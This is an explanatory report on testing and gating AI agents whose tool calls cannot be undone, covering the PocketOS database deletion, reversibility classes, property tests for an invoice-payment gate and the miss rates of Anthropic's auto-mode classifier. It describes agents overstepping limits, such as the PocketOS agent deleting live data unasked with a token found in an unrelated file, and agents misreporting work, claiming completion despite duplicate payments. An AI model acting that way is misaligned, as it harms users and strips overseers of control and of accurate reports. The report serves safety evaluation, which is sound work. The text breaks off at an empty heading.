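# Evaluating AI agents that take irreversible actions: property tests, replayed cases, human audits and planted errors

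## What makes an agent's action irreversible?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, not only through text. It may read files, send messages, pay invoices or delete data, and each request it makes to a tool, such as "pay this invoice", is a tool call. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use "agent" only for systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions. Many of these side effects are easy to reverse, but those that are not interfere with the usual way of improving software, which is to let it run, notice its mistakes and correct them.

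On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, a string that grants access to another company's service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over the whole Railway account. The agent then deleted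 the live data in nine seconds with a single tool call, `volumeDelete`, which required no confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

Accounts of what PocketOS lost differ mainly because they date from different days. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane was reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while customers arrived at rental counters that had no record of them. Techzine's report that the last few months of data could not be fully recovered describes this stage. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the restoration apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains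 on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The later accounts supersede the earlier ones on whether the data was recovered, but the rental firms still had to work without it for a weekend.

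### A definition that depends on who can undo the action

Whether the deletion was irreversible depends on whose means of recovery count. An action is irreversible when the party responsible for it lacks the means to fully restore what the action changed. PocketOS could not restore its database that Saturday, but it turned out that Railway could.

A tool call can become reversible without any change to the agents that might make it, as happened with Railway's `volumeDelete`. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* having made the same call on the wrong volume. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions through the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended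 the window to volumes that customers delete through the programming interface, as it announced on 1 May (Railway, 2026).

Whether lost data can be recovered also depends on how it was lost. Another customer, docrocket-mad, described losing production data to a command inside the database in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, and asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. The answer on Railway's forum was that the volume was intact, and that Railway could not roll back individual database commands for a customer without backups. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether an action is reversible from a list of tools alone. The description of the action should also include the backups, the provider's retention rules and the agent's credentials.

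### Five classes

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four groups: those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that a further action can compensate for, and those that nothing can compensate for. They take the idea from 1980s database research on "sagas", long transactions in which each step has a compensating step in case a later one fails. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (November 2026) offer a finer scale of five classes and apply it to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

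| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested freedom for the agent | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that is still private | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a budget agreed beforehand | 18 (3.4%) |
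| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

Exact restoration (R1) has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The party that needs to recover must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may satisfy only the first condition. The PocketOS deletion was R3 at best. It failed the second condition because only Railway could bring the data back, and arguably the third because the rental firms spent the weekend acting on a database with three months of data missing.

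The definition above covers more actions than the label R4. An R2 action is also irreversible under this definition because compensation leaves some difference behind, though that difference is usually tolerable.

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 fall into R4. These counts come from a draft inventory of tools and don't measure how often agents call them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions between people and agents and found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The two studies used different criteria for irreversibility, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both are consistent with many agents being able to take irreversible actions and seldom doing so.

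This kind of classification is useful to a gate, a check that allows a tool call, blocks it or escalates it to a person before the tool carries it out. Waghmare and Sufi's gate escalates R2, R3 and R4 calls by default and treats any tool it does not recognise as R4. They also tried it on 2,158 recorded agent runs. PocketOS had no such check on the path its agent took. It had given the model written instructions against destructive commands, but Crane complains that such instructions are advisory and enforce nothing.

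### Hard cases

Waghmare and Sufi class a company's accidental post of confidential figures as R4, even if the company deletes it within a minute, because deletion doesn't remove the figures from readers' memory. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Either classification can be right, depending on the message. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time, but it doesn't undo the leak of a password. An evaluator needs to know whether the harm comes from a false belief or from disclosure, and can't determine this from the tool name "send message".

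Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a refund command, an obvious form of compensation, does not prove that the remaining consequences are bounded. A customer whom an agent wrongly charged may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives. If the agent paid a third party, the refund also depends on someone else. The gate in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a compensable step as *w*(1 − *l*), where *w* is the confidence of the person who described the tool and *l* is the share of value that compensation fails to restore. A plan receives the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses any plan below 0.80. At full confidence, a cancellation with *l* = 0.1 would score 0.9 and pass, while one with *l* = 0.3 would score 0.7 and fail. The formula makes the judgement about lost value explicit, but a person still has to choose *l*.

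Restoring a file can do damage of its own. Suppose an agent wrongly edits a shared document, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and somebody puts back the copy saved before the agent's edit. The agent's error is gone and so is the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi ran this sequence on four variants of a test file:

- Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later work every time.
- A guard that restored the file only if nobody had touched it since kept the later work, but left the agent's error for a person to sort out.
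- A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the agent's changes from later ones, removed the error and kept the colleague's text when the two edits stood in separate paragraphs. When they fell on the same line, it too left the matter to a person.

In a similar test with a database, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to exactly its starting state, but also destroyed a row that someone had since added. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect recovery. These trials are small and artificial, so they cannot show how often such losses occur, but they do show that full restoration must preserve other people's later work.

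Even closing a browser tab can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the browser and the type of text field. In the same study, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three browsers restored the unsaved contents of a richer text editor.

### Severity is a separate question

Whether an action is irreversible is a separate question from how much harm it does. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* rates an agent's actions separately by their stakes and their reversibility, and adds as a further factor what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools. In this scheme, scheduling has low stakes and sending a communication is irreversible, so an invitation to the wrong meeting is both irreversible and trivial. The deletion of PocketOS's database was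 the opposite, reversible but serious. The data was recovered, but the company suffered an outage of more than 30 hours, as Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*. Waghmare and Sufi also insist on separating reversibility from harm, but their scale does not quite do so, because R3 covers changes to access and availability as a category, including some that an administrator could reverse in a moment.

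Sufi's review of 150 tools from the registry gives some evidence of how reliably people can assign the classes. Sufi declined to rate two tools for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. This was a weak test of agreement, since Sufi is an author of the scheme and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's proposals. The ratings mostly matched at the ends of the scale, where 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools kept their class. They agreed least on R1 (restorable), the highest class at which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking first. Only one of the registry's 31 R1 tools kept its class, and the other 30 moved up, five of them to R4. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could carry out the recovery. Both questions also arise in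 the conditions for exact restoration.

The labels that tool makers supply also don't settle which actions are irreversible. The Model Context Protocol lets a maker mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but has no mark for "compensable". Among the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, classes derived from these marks differed from the registry in 118 cases. For 20 tools, the marks would have let an agent proceed where the registry required approval. Because the registry is a draft, these disagreements don't show which labels are correct. Waghmare and Sufi also found that their software follows its own rules consistently, but this doesn't show that the rules are correct.

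### Why evaluation has to change

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts the errors of chatbots and agents. A user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer before it affects anything outside the conversation, but an agent's error may already have changed something in the world by the time someone notices it. An early irreversible step also leaves fewer ways to correct errors later in the task. Developers of ordinary software can release a version, collect complaints and fix it. When an agent's actions are irreversible, fixing the agent doesn't undo the losses that users report, so the evaluator has to find errors before they take effect.

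Average success is a poor guide to such errors. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which gives the agent a reason not to act in one of them. The agent earns credit only if it holds back in that task and acts in the other. An agent that always acts would score zero on the pairs, even if it succeeded at every ordinary task. Of 17 leading models from spring 2026, the best handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and 13 handled fewer than half. Restraint was largely independent of skill at the tasks, so a more capable model is not necessarily more careful. Some agents cancelled a flight, then found that no suitable replacement existed, and then reported that they could not complete the request. An evaluator who read only the final message might mistake this for caution, but the record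 of tool calls shows that the agent had already cancelled the flight and left the traveller without a ticket.

A trial run can do the harm it is meant to detect. The PocketOS agent was working in the staging environment, which is meant for safe experiments, but it had a key to the live system. Testing an agent that pays invoices by letting it pay real ones has the same problem. Such tests need a tool simulator, which answers the agent's tool calls without carrying them out, and an environment without live credentials.

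### A constructed example: the invoice agent

A hypothetical company's agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a week. It pays 8,000 on its own and sends 2,000 to staff. Of the 8,000 payments, 20 are wrong, and the company can't recall any of them. The agent is right in 99.75% of the payments it makes alone, but it still makes about 1,040 irrecoverable errors a year. Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy, it should not pay anything on its own, because a payment that nobody can recall or compensate is R4. The company lets it do so anyway to save time and money, so it needs to know how the agent fails.

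The invoice-paying agent will run into four problems. It will pay the same invoice twice after a time-out. An upgrade of the underlying model will make it worse at judging part-deliveries, where a supplier has sent only some of the goods. Fraudsters will invent a kind of false invoice that the agent has never seen. Someone's change to the system will switch off a safety rule without warning.

The company uses four layers of checks. Property tests automatically check that stated rules hold over many generated inputs, for example that the gate never allows an invoice to be paid twice. A replay corpus is a stored set of past invoices, with what the company knows of their outcomes. The company runs each new version of the agent on this set. In a sampled audit, staff review a sample of the agent's decisions from the week. Planted errors are faults or bad invoices that the company inserts, keeping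 a secret record of them, to test whether the other checks catch them.

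## Which rules must hold for every action, and how are they tested?

Some rules in a gate should have no exceptions. The invoice agent should never pay an invoice twice, whatever its model decides and however the network fails. Hand-picked examples test such a rule poorly, because the dangerous cases tend to be combinations that nobody thought of. Hughes points out in *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane* that software with *n* features needs a number of tests proportional to *n* to cover each feature alone, *n*² to cover every pair, and *n*³ to cover every triple. That is too many to write by hand, so Hughes recommends generating them.

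### From a rule to a small counterexample

Property testing became popular through *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a law, for example that reversing a list twice gives back the original. The tool then generates random lists, 100 by default, and reports any that break the law. The programmer only has to know something that is true of every right answer, not the right answer for each list.

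Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form. For a program *f*, the test tries to establish that

for every input *x*: if *x* is valid, then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds,

where *P* is the property. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so a generator draws a sample and an oracle evaluates *P* on each one. Either part can be too weak. If the oracle for a sorting program checks only that the output is in order, a program that loses half the items will pass.

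Claessen and Hughes give an example of a weak generator. They tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, and QuickCheck discarded every random list that was not in order. Short lists are much more likely to be in order by chance, so most of the remaining lists were short. All 100 cases passed, but only 19 involved a list with more than one element. They fixed this with a generator that builds ordered lists directly.

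When a test fails, the random input usually contains a lot of irrelevant detail. Well-Typed (2023) uses the false rule that *x* − *y* always equals *y* − *x*. A random counterexample might be 38 and 23, which leaves the programmer wondering what is special about those numbers. Shrinking repeatedly replaces the failing input with a smaller one that still fails, until it can't find any. In this example, it would end with something like 0 and 1.

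A gate's decision often depends on earlier events, so its tests need sequences of events as well as single inputs. *Stateful tests*, in the manual for the Python testing library Hypothesis, describes how to write such tests. The tester lists the possible actions and the conditions that must always hold. The library chooses the actions and their inputs, checks the conditions after every step, and prints a short program that reproduces any failure. *The sad state of property-based testing libraries* (2024) describes a test of this kind that compared LevelDB, a database, with a very simple model of what it should contain. The test found a failure within minutes and reduced it to 17 steps. Google took weeks to supply a fix, after which the same test found a different, 31-step failure within minutes.

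### The double payment

In the constructed example, the company wants at most one settled payment per invoice. If *S*(*i*) is the number of payments for invoice *i* that the bank has settled, then *S*(*i*) ≤ 1 must hold for every invoice after every sequence of events.

The company builds a tool simulator of the bank, with a ledger that only the test can read. The test generates random sequences in which invoices arrive, the agent asks to pay them, time passes and the system restarts. It uses scripted requests in place of the agent's model, because the rule has to hold whatever the model asks for. Each payment request has one of four outcomes:

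- The bank settles the payment and confirms it.
- The request fails before the bank settles anything, and the agent sees a time-out.
- The bank settles the payment but its reply gets lost, and the agent sees a time-out.
- The request is still on its way when the agent sees a time-out, and the bank settles it later.

The company's original gate checks only that staff have approved the supplier. The test breaks it almost at once with a payment, a lost reply and a retry. The developers then make the gate look up the bank's list of payments and block any invoice that is already on it. The next failure takes 34 events and involves nine invoices. Shrinking removes eight of the invoices and every event that doesn't matter, and leaves this:

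```
a = receive_invoice(amount=1)
pay(a)            # time-out; the request is still on its way
pay(a)            # the look-up finds nothing, the gate allows it, it settles
let_time_pass()   # the original request settles too
# settled payments for a: 2, allowed: 1
```

Models often repeat a write when the first request is delayed. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 episodes in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing and email. When a write had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, the same models repeated it in 56% of episodes, because they checked before the write had taken effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before sending the request again still produced a duplicate.

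Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. A request that times out may never take effect, or it may take effect very late. Until the late effect occurs, every look-up gives the same result in both cases. An agent that is sure to finish the job when the request has failed must eventually send it again, so it will also resend a request that is only delayed, creating a duplicate. The proof does not apply if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In Li's sandbox, waiting two minutes gave exactly one effect in 99% of episodes when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

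The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The service acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li changed the sandbox so that every write accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The rest came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry, which is a good reason to have the gate, rather than the model, attach the key.

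The key also has to stay the same for as long as a retry is possible. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a block of time, so a retry gets a new key if it falls in the next block or if the agent has reworded the payment reference. The invoice company's test would find this and print another short counterexample, with a longer pause between the two payments. A key made only from the supplier and the invoice number would pass the test.

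This still requires the bank to accept and honour keys. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the ACP checkout protocol required a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its version for the Model Context Protocol. An agent using the latter could therefore send a valid request to complete a purchase without protection against repeats.

Preventing duplicates doesn't establish whether the supplier has been paid. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software just after an action had taken effect. The software used keys and a log of actions but had no step for checking the outcome with the target system. It produced no duplicates in 100 trials, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100. The company therefore also needs a rule that every payment request ends up confirmed, ruled out or referred to a person. An empty look-up isn't enough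 to rule a payment out, because it can mean that the payment failed, is pending, or went through but isn't visible yet (*RetryBench*, 2026).

### Counting effects

The oracle for this test reads the bank's ledger because the agent's own report is nearly useless here. In Li's study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something. A check of the final result can miss the problem too. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned an error. In one attempt, the agent started again from the first coworker without checking whether that payment had gone through, and the user lost an extra $200. The attempt passed all eleven of the evaluator's requirements because the evaluator checked that each coworker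 had been sent $200 but didn't count the payments.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, report the same gap in the software that sits between an agent and its tools. They used scripted requests, without a language model, and two interchangeable suppliers that could carry out the same action. They killed the software at one of three moments and restarted it with the order of preference between the suppliers reversed. All 60 episodes eventually returned success, but 25 of them contained duplicate effects:

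| Moment of the crash | Duplicates with records only in memory | Duplicates with records on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action took effect | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| After the effect, before the supplier's reply | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| After the reply, before the caller received it | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In half of the episodes in each cell, the suppliers recognised repeated keys. This made a difference only in the cell with five duplicates, all from suppliers that did not recognise repeated keys. It did not help when the software had lost its records, because the software then turned to the other supplier, which had never seen the key. Waghmare and Sufi chose these conditions to provoke failures, so 25 out of 60 does not measure how often duplicates occur in practice. The invoice company can still use the conditions in its own generator. If it has a second payment provider as a fallback,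 the test should include restarts and changes of provider, and it should add up both providers' ledgers.

### Six rules for a gate

A gate for irreversible actions needs several rules, including the one against double payment. In the table, *g* is the gate's verdict, which can be allow, escalate or block, from least to most strict.

| Rule | Formal statement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| At most once | *S*(*i*) ≤ 1 for every invoice *i* | A retry after a time-out pays the supplier twice |
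| Cumulative limit | For every payee and every seven-day period, the sum of allowed payments ≤ *L* | Someone splits a large payment into small ones that each pass |
| Refusal when data are missing | If a required field of *x* is absent, unreadable or out of date, *g*(*x*) ≠ allow | The fraud check goes down and every payment passes |
| Bound approval | *g*(*x*, *t*) = allow under approval *a* only if *x* is exactly the action in *a*, *t* is before its expiry, and *a* has uses left | Staff approve $500 and the agent pays $5,000, or pays again next month |
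| Risk signals only tighten | If the signals *R*′ include all of *R*, then *g*(*x*, *R*′) is at least as strict as *g*(*x*, *R*) | A reassuring extra signal cancels a warning |
| No way around the gate | Every payment in the bank's ledger has an earlier gate decision that allowed it | The agent pays with a credential that bypasses the gate |

**Cumulative limit.** The sum has to include payments that the gate has allowed but the bank has not yet settled. Otherwise two requests that arrive together can each fit under the limit but jointly exceed it. A good test takes a payment that the gate refuses as too large, splits it into random pieces, submits them in random order and checks that the total the gate allows never exceeds *L*. It should also spread the pieces over several supplier records with the same bank account.

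**Missing data.** Xu compared software that refuses an action when its authorisation is invalid or stale with software that proceeds anyway. The refusing version carried out none of 100 unauthorised actions and the permissive version carried out all 100, which follows almost directly from how Xu built them. The effects on speed and completion are more informative. The simplest refusing version was no slower than the permissive one, but Xu's full system, which also logged actions and stored evidence of them, ran at about one-seventh of the permissive version's speed. The full system would not finish an action without stored evidence, so faults in writing that evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. The invoice company has to decide which missing fields should stop a payment.

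Waghmare and Sufi, in their work on reversibility classes, advise that a rule that relaxes an action's class from a strict default should apply only to a narrow safe form, not to every action that lacks an obviously dangerous word. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but a function inside it may change something.

*Permission to Retry* (2026) binds each approval to one organisation and user, one exact action, one version of the policy, an expiry time and a permitted number of effects. A payment that the gate has already sent can still settle after someone withdraws the approval, so the rule can only govern when the gate sends a payment. A retry needs permission that is still current, and either a working idempotency key or proof that the earlier attempt can no longer take effect.

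Adding a risk signal must never cause the gate to allow an action it would otherwise block. This rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose the gate blocks a payment when the average of its risk scores is at least 0.7. A new bank account scores 0.8, so the gate blocks the payment. If another check then adds a mild warning of 0.4, the average drops to 0.6 and the payment goes through. The test adds random risk signals to random payments and compares the verdicts before and after, so nobody has to decide what the right verdict was.

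**No action may bypass the gate.** Generated tests are weakest for this rule because they only exercise the routes the tester knows about. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a caller with its own credentials for a supplier can bypass their software entirely. The PocketOS agent did something like this when it used a token from an unrelated file. The company should search the agent's environment for credentials and compare the bank's ledger with the gate's log every day. A payment in the ledger with no matching decision in the log took a route that the tests missed.

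These rules are easiest to test when the gate is ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same input. A gate that relies on a language model has an error rate, and a few passed tests are not enough to estimate it.

### How much a pass is worth

If a fault occurs on a share *p* of the generated inputs, *n* independent tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 input in 100,000 triggers the fault, QuickCheck's default of 100 tests has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and 10,000 tests have a 9.5% chance. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 tests. The invoice agent makes 416,000 payments a year on its own, so if real invoices trigger the fault equally often, a gate that will probably pass 10,000 tests would fail about four times a year on average.

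Improving the test generator helps more than running more tests. Suppose that 1 payment in 1,000 times out, that 1 in 10 of those requests is still on its way, and that the agent retries too early 1 time in 10. The double payment then happens once in 100,000 payments. If the generator makes each condition occur half the time, 1 sequence in 8 triggers the fault, and 100 tests are practically certain to find it. For rare and irreversible failures, it is therefore better to generate problems more often than they occur in practice, although Claessen and Hughes considered random testing most effective when the test data resemble real data. The tester does have to know which kinds of problems to generate more often.

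A test can also pass without checking anything. Waghmare and Sufi's software for changing suppliers accepts a new supplier if it gives the expected result in every test case, and they found that it also accepted one when there were no test cases. Test reports should therefore include the number of sequences that contained a time-out followed by a retry. The company can also measure its tests' mutation score, which is the share of deliberately broken gates that the tests detect.

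Even a perfect result may show only that the software follows its rules. The classifier behind Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes passed all 738 of their checks, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules that the classifier applies. Another of their experiments suggests that at least one of those rules is wrong. Their registry lists a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, as restorable, but when a merge was pending, the documented way of undoing the commit didn't restore everything. Checks against the registry couldn't have revealed this error, so they had to run Git to find it.

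A separately written checker doesn't remove the problem if it works from the same specification. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, built one for a set of simulated workplace tasks and found no mismatch in 1,200 cases. Zhu treats this as evidence of consistency with the written policies but not as validation of their meaning, which no human annotators had reviewed. The invoice company could have the same problem with *S*(*i*) ≤ 1. If a supplier's contract allows payment in two instalments, a gate that passes every test will block the second one, so someone who knows the contracts has to review the rule.

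### Tests written by language models

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the software, and language models can now do much of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, write property tests, run them and report what it judged to be bugs. It produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% valid. The cost was about $10 per valid bug. Of the 21 reports the model ranked highest, 18 were valid. The reviewers' initial agreement was low, so the 56% is a rough figure.

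The agent raised some false alarms because it didn't know what the software was meant to do. It found that a function for computing the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports a different calendar.

Naziri and colleagues gave the same agent a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and harder targets, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports on ten programs. By the time of writing, the maintainers had confirmed 109, of which 65 were new, and rejected three. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The others were wrong results, which a test can find only if it specifies the right behaviour.

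This low rejection rate depended on heavy filtering. When the researchers examined 30 of the agent's raw test failures, only 30% were real faults. For a simpler tool that neither runs nor revises its tests, the figure was 13%. The difference between the tools is uncertain with samples this small, but most raw failures were false alarms in both cases. The agent's final test could also miss a real fault that the agent had already found. In one session, it reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure. Anyone who uses such an agent on a gate should therefore keep its reports as well as its tests.

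Neither study tested gates for AI agents. The closest parallel is that 78% of the properties in the later study came from documentation. A model could probably turn a company's written payment policy into tests in the same way, but it would also turn any mistakes in the policy into tests. Naziri and colleagues also found that properties were hard to test when a program didn't show the relevant behaviour. Testing is easier for both people and models when the gate records its reasons and the simulator shows every settled payment.

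### Rules that nobody has written

Property tests don't show which rules are missing. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gaps in three existing collections of safety tests for agents. Their method, SafeAudit, uses a language model to extract a short rule from each existing test case, such as "always confirm the recipient", and reduces these rules to a compact set. Another model lists plausible sequences of tool calls and turns them into new scenarios. The researchers then add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and drop each scenario once the agent handles it safely. Scenarios that remain unsafe after all the rules have been added count as uncovered by the existing tests.

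The SafeAudit paper reports that more than 20% of unsafe behaviours were still not covered across 12 simulated environments. This figure is a share of the scenarios SafeAudit generated, so it depends on the generator and does not estimate how often agents misbehave. It ranged from 5.6% to 78% in the main experiment, which used older and cheaper models, and from 6.6% to 13.4% with GPT-5 in five environments.

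The method probably overstates how many rules are missing. The rules were only instructions, which the agent could ignore or misapply, so some of the "uncovered" scenarios may have had a suitable rule that the agent didn't follow. A gate that enforced the same rules in code might have stopped the unsafe actions in those scenarios. The model that judged safety was also wrong in about 8.5% of cases on an earlier test.

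One of the scenarios, however, shows that the invoice company is missing a rule. A user asks an agent to answer an email about an invoice and to use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded email, which may be malicious. The six rules above would allow a payment through that link if it were the only payment for the invoice, fell within the limit, had complete data and needed no approval. The company needs a seventh rule requiring that the account to be paid was on file for that supplier before the invoice arrived.

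## How often does a gate that relies on a model's judgement err?

A fixed rule works when the gate can look up every fact the rule mentions, such as the bank account on file for a supplier. Other rules depend on what somebody meant. Suppose a manager at the fictional invoice company tells the agent to "clear the Hartmann backlog", which consists of nine ordinary invoices and one that the warehouse disputes. Whether the agent is authorised to pay the disputed invoice depends on whether the manager knew about the dispute and on what people in that office mean by "clear". No programmer can list all such messages in advance, so some gates use a language model to decide.

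A gate can be wrong about whether anyone authorised an action and about what the action will do. The benchmark *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents each of its 50 scenarios with four different authorisations, and a gate that checks only the operation will give the same verdict all four times. The text of a command doesn't always reveal its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes a project's build files and compiles the project again. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means.

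### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate of this kind called auto mode. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran commands or changed files, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how a second model took over most of these decisions. Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers:

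1. Tools that only read or search go ahead, as do actions that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands through unchecked.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also go ahead, on the grounds that the user can review them later with version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

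The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same input again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. The agent gets the reason for any block and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user.

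The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. It left out the results because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overreaching actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

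If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, a classifier that isn't shown the results can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a list from one the agent made up.

### The March 2026 results

A gate's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. Anthropic measured these rates on three sets of cases. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work. The second was 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

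| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can remove false blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It reduces false blocks from 850 to 40 in 10,000 acceptable calls, but it also releases some dangerous actions the first stage had rightly stopped.

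In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user told an agent to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the classifier treated the user's request as permission. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

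A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases corresponds to nine misses, which is too few for a precise estimate. A common formula for the 95% interval, published by Wilson in 1927, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 9/52, it gives an interval from 9% to 30%. The gate may therefore miss one dangerous action in 11 or nearly one in three. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take some 220 cases. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but it describes only leaks of the kind that Anthropic generated.

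The interval allows for chance but not for how Anthropic chose and used the 52 cases. The set includes only overreaching actions that somebody noticed, and the ones nobody noticed may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to compare designs, and a classifier often does better on cases its developers tuned it on than on new ones. Both problems suggest that the true miss rate may be above 17%.

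Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully. The company advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Ambiguous requests

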